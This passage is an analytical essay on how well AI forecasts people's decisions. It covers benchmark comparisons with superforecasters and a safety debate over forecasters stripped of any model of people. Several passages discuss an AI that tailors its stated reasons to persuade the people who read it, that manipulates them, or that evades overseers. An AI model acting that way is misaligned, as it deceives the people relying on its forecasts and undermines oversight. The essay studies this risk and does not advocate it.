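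The institute acknowledges some of these problems. It says that the statistical extrapolation it uses to compare the two groups becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed 41% of the time.

Another objection is that forecasters can see the crowd's answer. For each market question, ForecastBench shows them the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) worked out in *The Copier Line* what someone would score by just submitting that price. On the institute's index, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50.

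| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The institute's simple baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the market price. That price already reflects other people's judgment about the companies and politicians involved, so a model can score well on whether a minister will resign by repeating the price, without analyzing the minister at all. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd considered them nearly settled.

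The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. So the comparison between AI and people is fair in this respect, but it is weak evidence about whether either can predict an actor without help from a crowd. The human score is also based on only 57 market questions that have resolved so far.

Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that comes closer to isolating one actor's decisions. It compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based forecasts. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters stayed at 100% for a cut, while the AI was below 90% for a time. The superforecasters' advantage was real but small, since a 90% forecast for something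 that happens adds only 0.01 to a Brier score. The Fed also signals its intentions more clearly than most actors do.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. No results seem to be public as of early December.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids both the old human baseline and some of the copying. Ten professional forecasters answer current questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the AI systems, or bots. It combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, each team's score depends on the probability it gave to what happened:

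Bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave 41% to an outcome that happened and the professionals gave it 50%, the bots score about −20. That was roughly their average in the second quarter of 2025. Their average was −1.25 in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, which is like giving 49.9% where the professionals gave 50%. The professionals are still ahead, but their lead is far too small to rule out chance. Four of the ten individual professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

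Metaculus also broke down the spring results by type of question, which gives a rough idea of where the bots are weaker.

| Type of question | Bots' score, second quarter of 2025 | Bots' score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |

In spring 2026, the bots did better than professionals on numeric questions, which mostly ask how a series will continue, and slightly worse on yes-or-no questions, which more often depend on a decision. A typical numeric question asked for the average price of gasoline in April, while a typical yes-or-no question asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. A year earlier, however, the bots had done worse on numeric questions than on yes-or-no ones. Metaculus warns against giving these differences much weight, because the spring 2026 comparison included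 only 27 numeric questions and nine multiple-choice ones.

Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he thinks they are now close. When he wrote that in August, bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament. He works with a company that makes one of these bots, but the leaderboard is public.

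AI may be further behind on conditional forecasts, which safety planners often need. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. People at the institute told Alexander that they still thought AI was worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters, and that they expected a better measurement within a few months. A planner who asks what China would do if the United States paused may therefore get a poorer answer than the leaderboards suggest, even if the AI understands Chinese politics well.

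### Twenty-five questions per subject

None of these comparisons sorts questions by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) does, using 150 questions, 25 in each of six subjects, that opened on prediction platforms between January and July 2025. It tested four models that are now well out of date: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models couldn't search the web, but in a second test they received up to ten news excerpts per question.

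| Subject | Accuracy without news, range | Average without news | Average with news | GPT-5's Brier score without news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84–88% | 85% | 80% | 0.14 |
| Technology | 64–72% | 68% | 58% | 0.24 |
| Politics | 64–72% | 67% | 68% | 0.21 |
| Entertainment | 52–68% | 63% | 49% | 0.24 |
| Sports | 48–60% | 52% | 59% | 0.28 |
| Finance | 40–56% | 47% | 59% | 0.26 |

The models did best on wars and treaties and worst on finance, where forecasters have long series of past prices. If AI were weak at predicting actors' decisions, we would expect the opposite. The difference of 38 percentage points is too large to be due to chance alone, even with only 25 questions per subject.

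One possible explanation is that governments usually didn't take the action the question asked about. A forecaster who always answers "no" will then score well on questions such as whether a treaty will be signed by June. Karkar and Chopra don't report how many of the questions resolved "no", but one odd result makes a rough estimate possible.

GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions correctly, yet its Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. These two results are incompatible if it gave each answer it chose a probability of at least 50%. Each correct answer would then add at most 0.25 to the total and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could be no higher than (22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 25 = 0.34.

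The likely cause is a mix-up between two meanings of confidence. In one printed answer, a model that put "yes" at 34% reported "no" with a confidence of 0.66. If GPT-4.1 did the same and the scoring treated its confidence as the probability of "yes", it lost points whenever it was right about a "no". Suppose its confidence was always 70%. Each question that resolved "no" would add 0.7² = 0.49, and each that resolved "yes" would add 0.3² = 0.09. If s is the share that resolved "no":

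0.49s + 0.09(1 − s) = 0.40, so s ≈ 78%

With a confidence of 80%, s, the share of questions that resolved "no", would be 60%. So most geopolitics questions probably resolved "no". Always answering "no" would then have been right 60–78% of the time, which accounts for much of the models' accuracy but perhaps not all.

Comparing the models with the base rate gives a similar result. If 78% of the questions resolved "no", assigning every event a 22% chance would give a Brier score of 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.17. GPT-5 scored 0.14, which is 0.03 better. In finance, if about half the questions resolved "yes", forecasting the base rate would score 0.25, and GPT-5's 0.26 was slightly worse. Improvement over the base rate therefore differs only slightly between the two subjects, despite the large gap in accuracy.

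The finance questions were also hard for reasons unrelated to social modeling. One was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 within two days, when it stood near 6,000. Traders had already used any obvious information to set the price, so even an excellent forecaster could do little better than guess. If the question had been whether the index would stay above 4,000, accuracy on finance would have looked much better.

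Adding news raised average accuracy in finance by 12 points and lowered it in geopolitics by five. For example, a model was asked in April 2025 whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, which depended largely on Donald Trump. Without news, it gave a probability of 12%. With reports of recent increases, including one to 145%, it gave 42%. Tariffs did not go above 150%. The model gave too much weight to the news of what Trump had done and threatened. A forecaster who held to the base rate would have done better, as would one who was good at telling which threats he meant.

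### A war in eleven moments

In 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute reported that individuals' decisions are a main obstacle to using AI to warn governments of wars. The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026 offered a test of AI forecasting, because several individuals made sudden decisions that no model could have learned about in training.

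In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. At each moment, they gave five models the news published up to then and asked for a probability. The score for a question is 1 minus the gap between the probability and the outcome, so higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. The right-hand column below leaves out the lowest-scoring question in each group.

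| Theme | Questions | Average score | Without the worst question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 | about 0.84 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Escalation and new countries joining | 13 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Political signaling and leadership | 7 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

This is what we would expect if the premise is right. The models were good at tracing how an attack on a refinery would affect oil prices and shipping insurance, but worse at predicting what leaders would do. The gap between economics and politics stays about the same when the worst question in each group is removed, so one bad miss doesn't explain it.

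The individual questions also mostly fit this pattern. Among the economic questions, the models scored worst, about 0.34, on whether navies would escort merchant ships, which is a choice by governments. Their lowest score overall, 0.18, was on whether Iran would abandon its commitments not to build nuclear weapons. They gave this an average probability of 82%, and it didn't happen. They seem to have reasoned that a government under attack would have no more use for a treaty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that formally leaving would have very serious consequences for Iran, but still gave a probability of 66%.

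But the models predicted some of the biggest decisions well. The day before the United States attacked Iran, they put the probability of a strike at 81% on average. Claude got this right by modeling Trump's incentives. It argued that he had sent such a large force that he would lose credibility by bringing it home without a deal. Some models were less consistent when Li and colleagues asked whether the United States might prefer sanctions or diplomacy to military action. GPT-5.4 gave this a 60% chance, having just put the chance of strikes at 75%.

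There are several reasons to be careful with these scores:

- The economic questions may have been easier for anyone. One asked whether attacks on tankers could make oil prices volatile. Without human forecasts of the same questions, we can't tell whether the models were weak on politics or the politics was hard.
- Li and colleagues counted an event as not having happened if it hadn't happened by the time they wrote, which was sometimes little more than a week later. Gas prices can jump in a day, but a government may take months to leave a treaty.
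- The scoring rewards overconfidence. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect 0.58 by saying so and 0.70 by claiming to be certain. A Brier score would reward the honest answer.
- Some later news seems to have reached the models. When Li and colleagues asked, as of 28 February, whether Iran would retaliate, Claude gave 95% and cited reports that Iranian missiles had already hit American bases.

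Li and colleagues treat the numbers as a supplement to a close reading of the models' reasoning. The study is still better evidence on this point than accuracy by subject in 2025, because a forecaster couldn't score well by assuming that nothing would change. It suggests that AI is weaker when several leaders are reacting to one another, but it doesn't show how much weaker, or whether people would have done better.

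### The missing experiment

All of these systems have a great deal of information about people. When one of them correctly predicts that a president will order an attack, it may have used that information, or it may have reached the same answer from troop movements and earlier wars. Scores on political questions therefore can't show whether social modeling is necessary or would help. Green's role-play experiments had a related problem, because the methods they compared differed in more than the amount of social modeling. Measuring what social knowledge contributes would require removing it from a forecaster and checking how much worse the forecasts get.

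ForecastBench already does this with market prices. The institute's baseline models answer the same questions with and without the price, and the difference between the scores shows how much the price helps them. Removing social knowledge is much harder. Telling a model to ignore people's motives probably wouldn't work. Li and colleagues cite research which found that models told to pretend they don't know an outcome forecast differently from how they would if they really didn't know it.

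A stricter method would be to train two small models from scratch. The researchers would remove text about people's motives, beliefs and reactions from one model's training data. They would remove the same amount of randomly chosen text from the other's, since a model trained on less text may be worse at everything. Filtering would never be perfect, because even a history of steel prices mentions what governments wanted, so the researchers would also have to test how well each model could still predict what people think.

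Both models would then forecast two sets of open questions, one about decisions by a few actors and one about trends. The researchers would sort the questions in advance, choose sets in which about the same share was likely to resolve "yes", and withhold market prices. Suppose the Brier scores came out like this:

| Model | Decisions | Trends |
|---|---|---|
| Random text removed | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Social text removed | 0.20 | 0.12 |

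Removing social text worsens forecasts of decisions by 0.05 and forecasts of trends by 0.01, so the effect specific to decisions is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If that difference were near zero, it would cast serious doubt on the premise that forecasting actors well requires social modeling, at least for models of that size.

The experiment would need far more questions than Karkar and Chopra's 25 per subject. If the difference between the two models' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, it would need about 400 questions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04. That is feasible, since each ForecastBench round has 500 questions, but many of them wouldn't fit either set.

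The researchers could also test each degree of social modeling separately. They could give a single model only base rates in one version of the test, the actors' options and payoffs in another, and their public statements as well in a third. This would take less work, because they would only have to change the model's input. But the model would still have whatever it learned in training, so the test would measure the value of the information rather than the value of being able to reason about people.

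A less accurate forecast harms a planner only if it changes a decision, and a Brier score alone doesn't measure that. So the researchers should attach a decision to each question beforehand and count how often the two models' forecasts would lead to different choices.

A game might provide a first answer sooner. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations, to study how well AI forecasts cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to measure the probability of each outcome. They could use the same method to test social modeling. One forecaster would see only the map and each side's resources, while another would also see how the players had treated their rivals in earlier games. If the second forecaster was much better at predicting who would attack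 whom, that would be some evidence for the premise, although Freeciv players don't face elections or rivals who react to published forecasts.

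## What a forecaster without models of people could still deliver

Since 2019, safety researchers have debated whether advanced AI should have social knowledge, but they have mostly discussed AI that designs or invents things. Forecasting is a harder case, because much of what safety planners want to know is what people will do. Nobody has yet removed social knowledge from a forecaster to see how much worse it gets.

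### The proposal and its difficulties

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) called for more research on safe AI that has no models of what people want, approve of or think, partly because such AI would be easier to check. Suppose an AI designs a transit system and the city's planners like the design. If the AI knows nothing about people, the design probably looks good because it is good, but an AI that knows what planners approve of may have found a bad design that looks good.

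This matters less for forecasts that anyone can check against the outcome within months. But readers of a forecast about 2040 can judge it only by the reasons given, and a forecaster that models its readers can choose reasons they will find convincing.

Kumar and Garrabrant also think that a system that models people accurately is very close in design to one that manipulates them, so a bug might turn the first into the second. A more speculative worry is that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer.

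They concede several difficulties. It isn't obvious how to use such a system well, because someone has to turn a human need into a precise task that makes no reference to people. Information about people also gets in by accident. A transit system is designed for people to use, and even an abstract puzzle contains traces of its author. Similarly, a chart of a company's spending on chips partly reflects what its executives wanted, so a forecaster that extends the curve learns something about them, though not enough to persuade them to do anything. Finally, modeling people may be the best way to do some tasks, possibly including predicting a company's decisions.

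### Shah's reply, and AI confined to science

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that leaving out models of people would sacrifice too much usefulness. He thinks the most useful systems will be those with the most information about what people want, and that any system with that much information can model people. A developer could accept the loss only if the world coordinated very closely or if that developer was far ahead of everyone else. Even then, the system would have to help its developer without accounting for how society would respond to its actions, so it could not predict for a planner how China would react to an American pause.

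By 2021, when Shah and Scott Garrabrant debated the proposal, Garrabrant had a different main reason for it. He thought overseers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw little hope that they could tell whether a system thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them. A ban on all models of people might therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on misusing such models.

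Shah was more optimistic about oversight, though he agreed that it gets harder when a system's task is close to manipulation. He suggested that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, with physics near the low end and sales near the high end. Forecasting tasks cover most of that range, from predicting the price of chips, which is close to physics, to predicting which argument would persuade a senator, which is close to sales.

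In 2020 Evan Hubinger described a version of the idea called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else. Hubinger thought this could bring enormous economic gains. But such a model couldn't help make other AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people, and it might still make dangerous AI easier to build.

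Finnveden wants understanding to come before building. A forecaster that could only predict technology would be less worrying than an inventor with the same limits, since a prediction that AI will soon be able to design pathogens also gives governments time to prepare. But the forecaster would still leave out policy and geopolitical strategy, which are a large part of what Finnveden means by understanding.

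### From chip prices to court decisions

Under the strictest limits, a forecaster could use only technical quantities. It could predict how many operations a dollar will buy, how fast algorithms will improve, or how often a model will do something dangerous in conditions like those of its tests. Some of these forecasts are very valuable, since a wrong estimate of how fast algorithms would improve caused most of the error in Cotra's forecast of human-level AI. But the forecaster couldn't predict the size of the largest training run, because that depends on how much companies spend.

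Giving it data on spending would solve that problem, at least while the trend lasts. But a forecaster given only numbers can't tell why they changed. *World2TS* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three AI systems could extend data series from six fields, including electricity demand, share prices and Covid cases, with and without background information that included earlier events such as policy decisions and disruptions. The information reduced the error in 49 of 54 comparisons, though these overlap because they include three measures of error for the same forecasts. One system's average error on the health data fell by 29%. But for electricity demand and pedestrian counts, the most accurate forecaster was a specialised model given only the numbers.

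The events also included storms and holidays, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from knowing what people had decided. But all of the events had already happened when the systems made their forecasts. Likewise, a restricted forecaster couldn't predict an export ban, but once the government announced one, it could revise its estimate of how much computing power China will have.

It could also use base rates to predict some decisions. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflicts. One of its benchmarks assumes that a country's death toll in a future month will resemble the toll in one of the previous 12 months. If 100 people died in each of three of those months and nobody died in the other nine, the benchmark gives a 25% chance of 100 deaths in any coming month. This requires no knowledge of what generals or presidents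 want and may work well while a war continues, but after 12 months without deaths it gives a 0% chance of a new war.

Base rates have predicted US Supreme Court decisions surprisingly well. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) compared forecasts from legal experts and a statistical model, made before the Court heard each case of its 2002 term. The model relied on patterns in 628 earlier cases, using six features such as which lower court a case came from and whether that court's ruling was liberal or conservative. It predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 59% for the experts.

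The experts did slightly better than the model on individual justices' votes (68%, compared with 67%), but were worst at predicting Sandra Day O'Connor, who often had the deciding vote. They were clearly better on technical questions of procedure. In one such case, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous decision, while the model predicted a 5–4 vote the other way.

*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) applied a similar approach to nearly two centuries of cases. Its model was right about 70.2% of 28,000 decisions, compared with 66% for legal experts, according to Digital Trends. But few decisions about AI have a record like the Court's. The Court is unusually easy to forecast from base rates because it decides dozens of cases a year under stable rules and overturns most of the rulings it agrees to review.

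### Two choices the forecaster can't predict

Suppose a planner wants to know the chance that in the next year a company releases a model with some dangerous capability before it has adequate safeguards.

Chance of an unsafe release = chance the capability arrives × chance the company then releases the model × chance the government doesn't block it

A technical forecaster puts the first figure at 0.8. It has no information about the company or the government, so each of the other two could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

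Lowest: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.03

Highest: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

Making the first figure more exact doesn't narrow the range. If the forecaster became certain that the capability would arrive, the range would widen to between 0.04 and 0.64. If someone who knew the company and the government could narrow each of the other two figures to between 0.4 and 0.6, the range would shrink to between 0.13 and 0.29.

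The technical forecast is much more useful when it gives a low probability. If the capability has a 5% chance of arriving, the chance of an unsafe release can't be above 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 3%, whatever the company and the government are like. A planner who would act only on a risk above 10% could ignore any capability with less than about a 16% chance of arriving, because 0.16 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.10. The restricted forecaster could therefore rule out some dangers, but it couldn't show which of the remaining ones were likely.

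Base rates would narrow the range, provided there were enough similar cases. Suppose companies went ahead in six of ten earlier cases, and governments let five of those six releases continue. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record gives rates of 7/12 and 6/8, so the chance of an unsafe release is 0.8 × 0.58 × 0.75, or about 35%. But ten cases are consistent with a true rate for companies of anywhere from about 35% to 80%, and that uncertainty alone allows any answer between 21% and 48%. The government's record may also be misleading if most of the six releases came before June 2026, when the Commerce Department showed it was willing to make a company withdraw a model.

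### Letting people supply the missing forecasts

The forecaster could instead leave the two choices for people to estimate, and work out how precise they need to be. Suppose the planner should prepare if the chance of an unsafe release is above 25%, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the government won't block the model. If x is the chance that the company releases it:

0.8 × x × 0.7 > 0.25, so x > 0.45

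The planner then only has to judge whether the chance of a release is above 45%. Someone who has dealt with the company for years might be sure the chance is higher than that, even if they couldn't give an exact figure.

The people who make these choices need even less help forecasting them. A company's board decides whether to release its own model, so it needs to know what would happen if it did, and much of that is technical. A government deciding whether to block the model can ask the company about its plans. A small nonprofit is in a worse position, because it controls neither choice and may not get an honest answer about either. A restricted forecaster would therefore be most useful to the people with the most power over AI.

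Finnveden worries most about mistakes by these same people, since he thinks most takeover risk comes from "unforced errors" by leaders who underestimate it. If he is right, forecasts of what AI systems can do and how they behave might bring much of the benefit of early forecasting AI, even without forecasts of companies or governments. Suppose every leader in a race thinks there is a 5% chance that continuing will lead to a takeover, and technical forecasts convince them that it is 25%, which is above the 20% at which Finnveden expects countries to stop. If the forecasts raised their estimates only to 15%, the race might go on as before.

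Leaders might also find it easier to believe a forecaster that couldn't tailor its reasons to them. An official who suspects that an AI company's model exaggerates or plays down the danger might accept the same risk estimate from a system that can't predict what officials find persuasive.

### Why people may be a poor substitute

This division of labor gives people the part they are bad at. Green's experts predicted the decisions in real conflicts barely better than chance, and the legal experts did worse than a model that used six facts about each case. Suppose the true figures for the company and the government are 0.6 and 0.7, but the planner estimates 0.4 and 0.5. The chance of an unsafe release is then 34%, but the planner calculates 16% and doesn't prepare. Role-play could improve the planner's estimates, but it would take several sessions for each important decision.

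The work also grows quickly when decisions depend on one another. If a scenario has five yes-or-no decisions in a row and each depends on all the earlier ones, people have to supply 31 probabilities (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). A forecaster that modeled the actors could estimate all of these itself.

It would also be hard to keep knowledge of people out of the forecaster. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that these models have shown surprising skill at inferring what others think, although the results are mixed. Researchers can try to filter a topic out of the training data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes for knowledge related to biological threats. But that topic is narrow, and almost every news story mentions what somebody wants.

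Removing the knowledge afterwards might be worse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes existing capabilities as extremely hard to remove. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) reports that disturbing the small set of parameters most important to a model's theory of mind also affects how well it understands language, so the forecaster might get worse at reading technical reports. Teaching the forecaster not to talk about minds wouldn't be enough. According to *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), safety training can stop models from claiming to have minds while leaving their theory of mind intact.

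Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of people. But a forecaster that had never seen human text couldn't read about an export ban, so it would lose much of what Liu and colleagues' systems gained from knowing about events. Training a system to make long-range forecasts could also teach it about people. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, expects developers to train AI with human feedback for forecasts more than a year ahead, because they won't have outcomes to train it on. Garrabrant and Shah agreed that a system picks up information about people when people judge how it reasons, even if it is reasoning about physics.

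Leaders also already have access to AI forecasters that draw on extensive information about people and do about as well as superforecasters on many questions. Few leaders would give these up for a system that couldn't predict whether Congress will pass a bill. A forecaster without models of people might still be useful as a check. If the usual system predicted that a dangerous capability was five years away and the restricted one predicted two, planners would have a good reason to find out why.

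### Designs in between

A developer could also allow some social modeling and forbid the rest.

| What the forecaster may do | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Read about past decisions but not predict new ones | Trends that take new policies into account | Any warning before a decision |
| Predict institutions but not named individuals | Routine decisions by courts, agencies and large companies | Decisions that depend on one person |
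| Work out the best moves from payoffs that people supply | Problems like the veto game between Congress and the president | Cases where nobody knows what an actor wants |
| Model beliefs and intentions but not influence | Most forecasts of companies and states | How an actor would respond to an offer or a warning |

France has tried something like the second design with its judges. ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty* translates a rule that forbids anyone to reuse identifiable data about judges to evaluate, analyze or predict their professional behavior. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) reports that the rule was partly a response to a machine-learning study of asylum cases that found large differences between judges.

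A forecaster that can predict only institutions would miss those differences. Suppose two judges hear equal numbers of asylum cases, and one grants 20% of applications while the other grants 60%. Always forecasting the court's overall rate of 40% gives an average Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for forecasting each judge's own rate. That is a small loss of accuracy over many cases, but an applicant who gets the stricter judge has a 20% chance of asylum, half the court's overall rate. Decisions about AI can depend just as heavily on individuals. A few officials decided to stop Fable, so a forecast about "the Commerce Department" would have been of little use without some idea of who those officials were.

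Banning names is also a poor way to ban social modeling. Martin and colleagues' model used separate patterns in each justice's votes, so a rule like France's would forbid it, even though it didn't model any justice's thinking. And a forecaster can model a person's beliefs without knowing the person's name. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models a profile of an unnamed Supreme Court justice's legal views, drawn from the justice's earlier opinions, and asked them to predict how that justice would answer the main question in a case.

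Zheng and colleagues used each of 110 cases twice, once for the justice who wrote the Court's opinion and once for the justice who wrote the dissent. Without a profile of the justice, a model gave the same answer both times and so was right half the time. With one, the models were right 62% of the time on average, and the best was right 71% of the time. Accuracy rose from 9% to 41% on the dissents but fell from 91% to 83% on the Court's opinions. The models may have remembered some of the outcomes, since the cases were in the past and models without a profile sided with the Court 91% of the time. They may also have guessed who some of the justices were, since there were only eleven. Even so, a developer who wanted to prevent belief modeling would have to remove the profiles as well as the names.

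Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a more direct restriction, in which an AI may model minds only in ways that its developers have approved. The developers might let it model a company as a profit maximiser, for instance, but not model the chief executive in detail. They would need a reliable way to detect when the AI tried to model a person, even as part of modelling something that people partly affect. People partly affect almost everything a forecaster of AI progress would model, from chip prices to the electricity supply. One commenter there wrote that it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a large loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety.

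Banning only influence modeling would lose much less, but it is hard to separate from other forecasting. Suppose someone asks whether Anthropic would withdraw a model if the government requested it. The forecaster does the same work whoever asks, but the answer gives a journalist a forecast about two other parties, while it gives the official deciding whether to make the request a forecast of how to influence Anthropic.

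A developer could instead limit the questions, for example by refusing to compare how different messages would affect a particular person. The planner could still ask whether a lab would keep to a voluntary wait after a rival's release, but not which argument would persuade its chief executive to do so. This would make the forecaster harder to misuse, but it wouldn't satisfy Garrabrant, because the system would still contain detailed models of people and its overseers would still have to work out what it was using them for.
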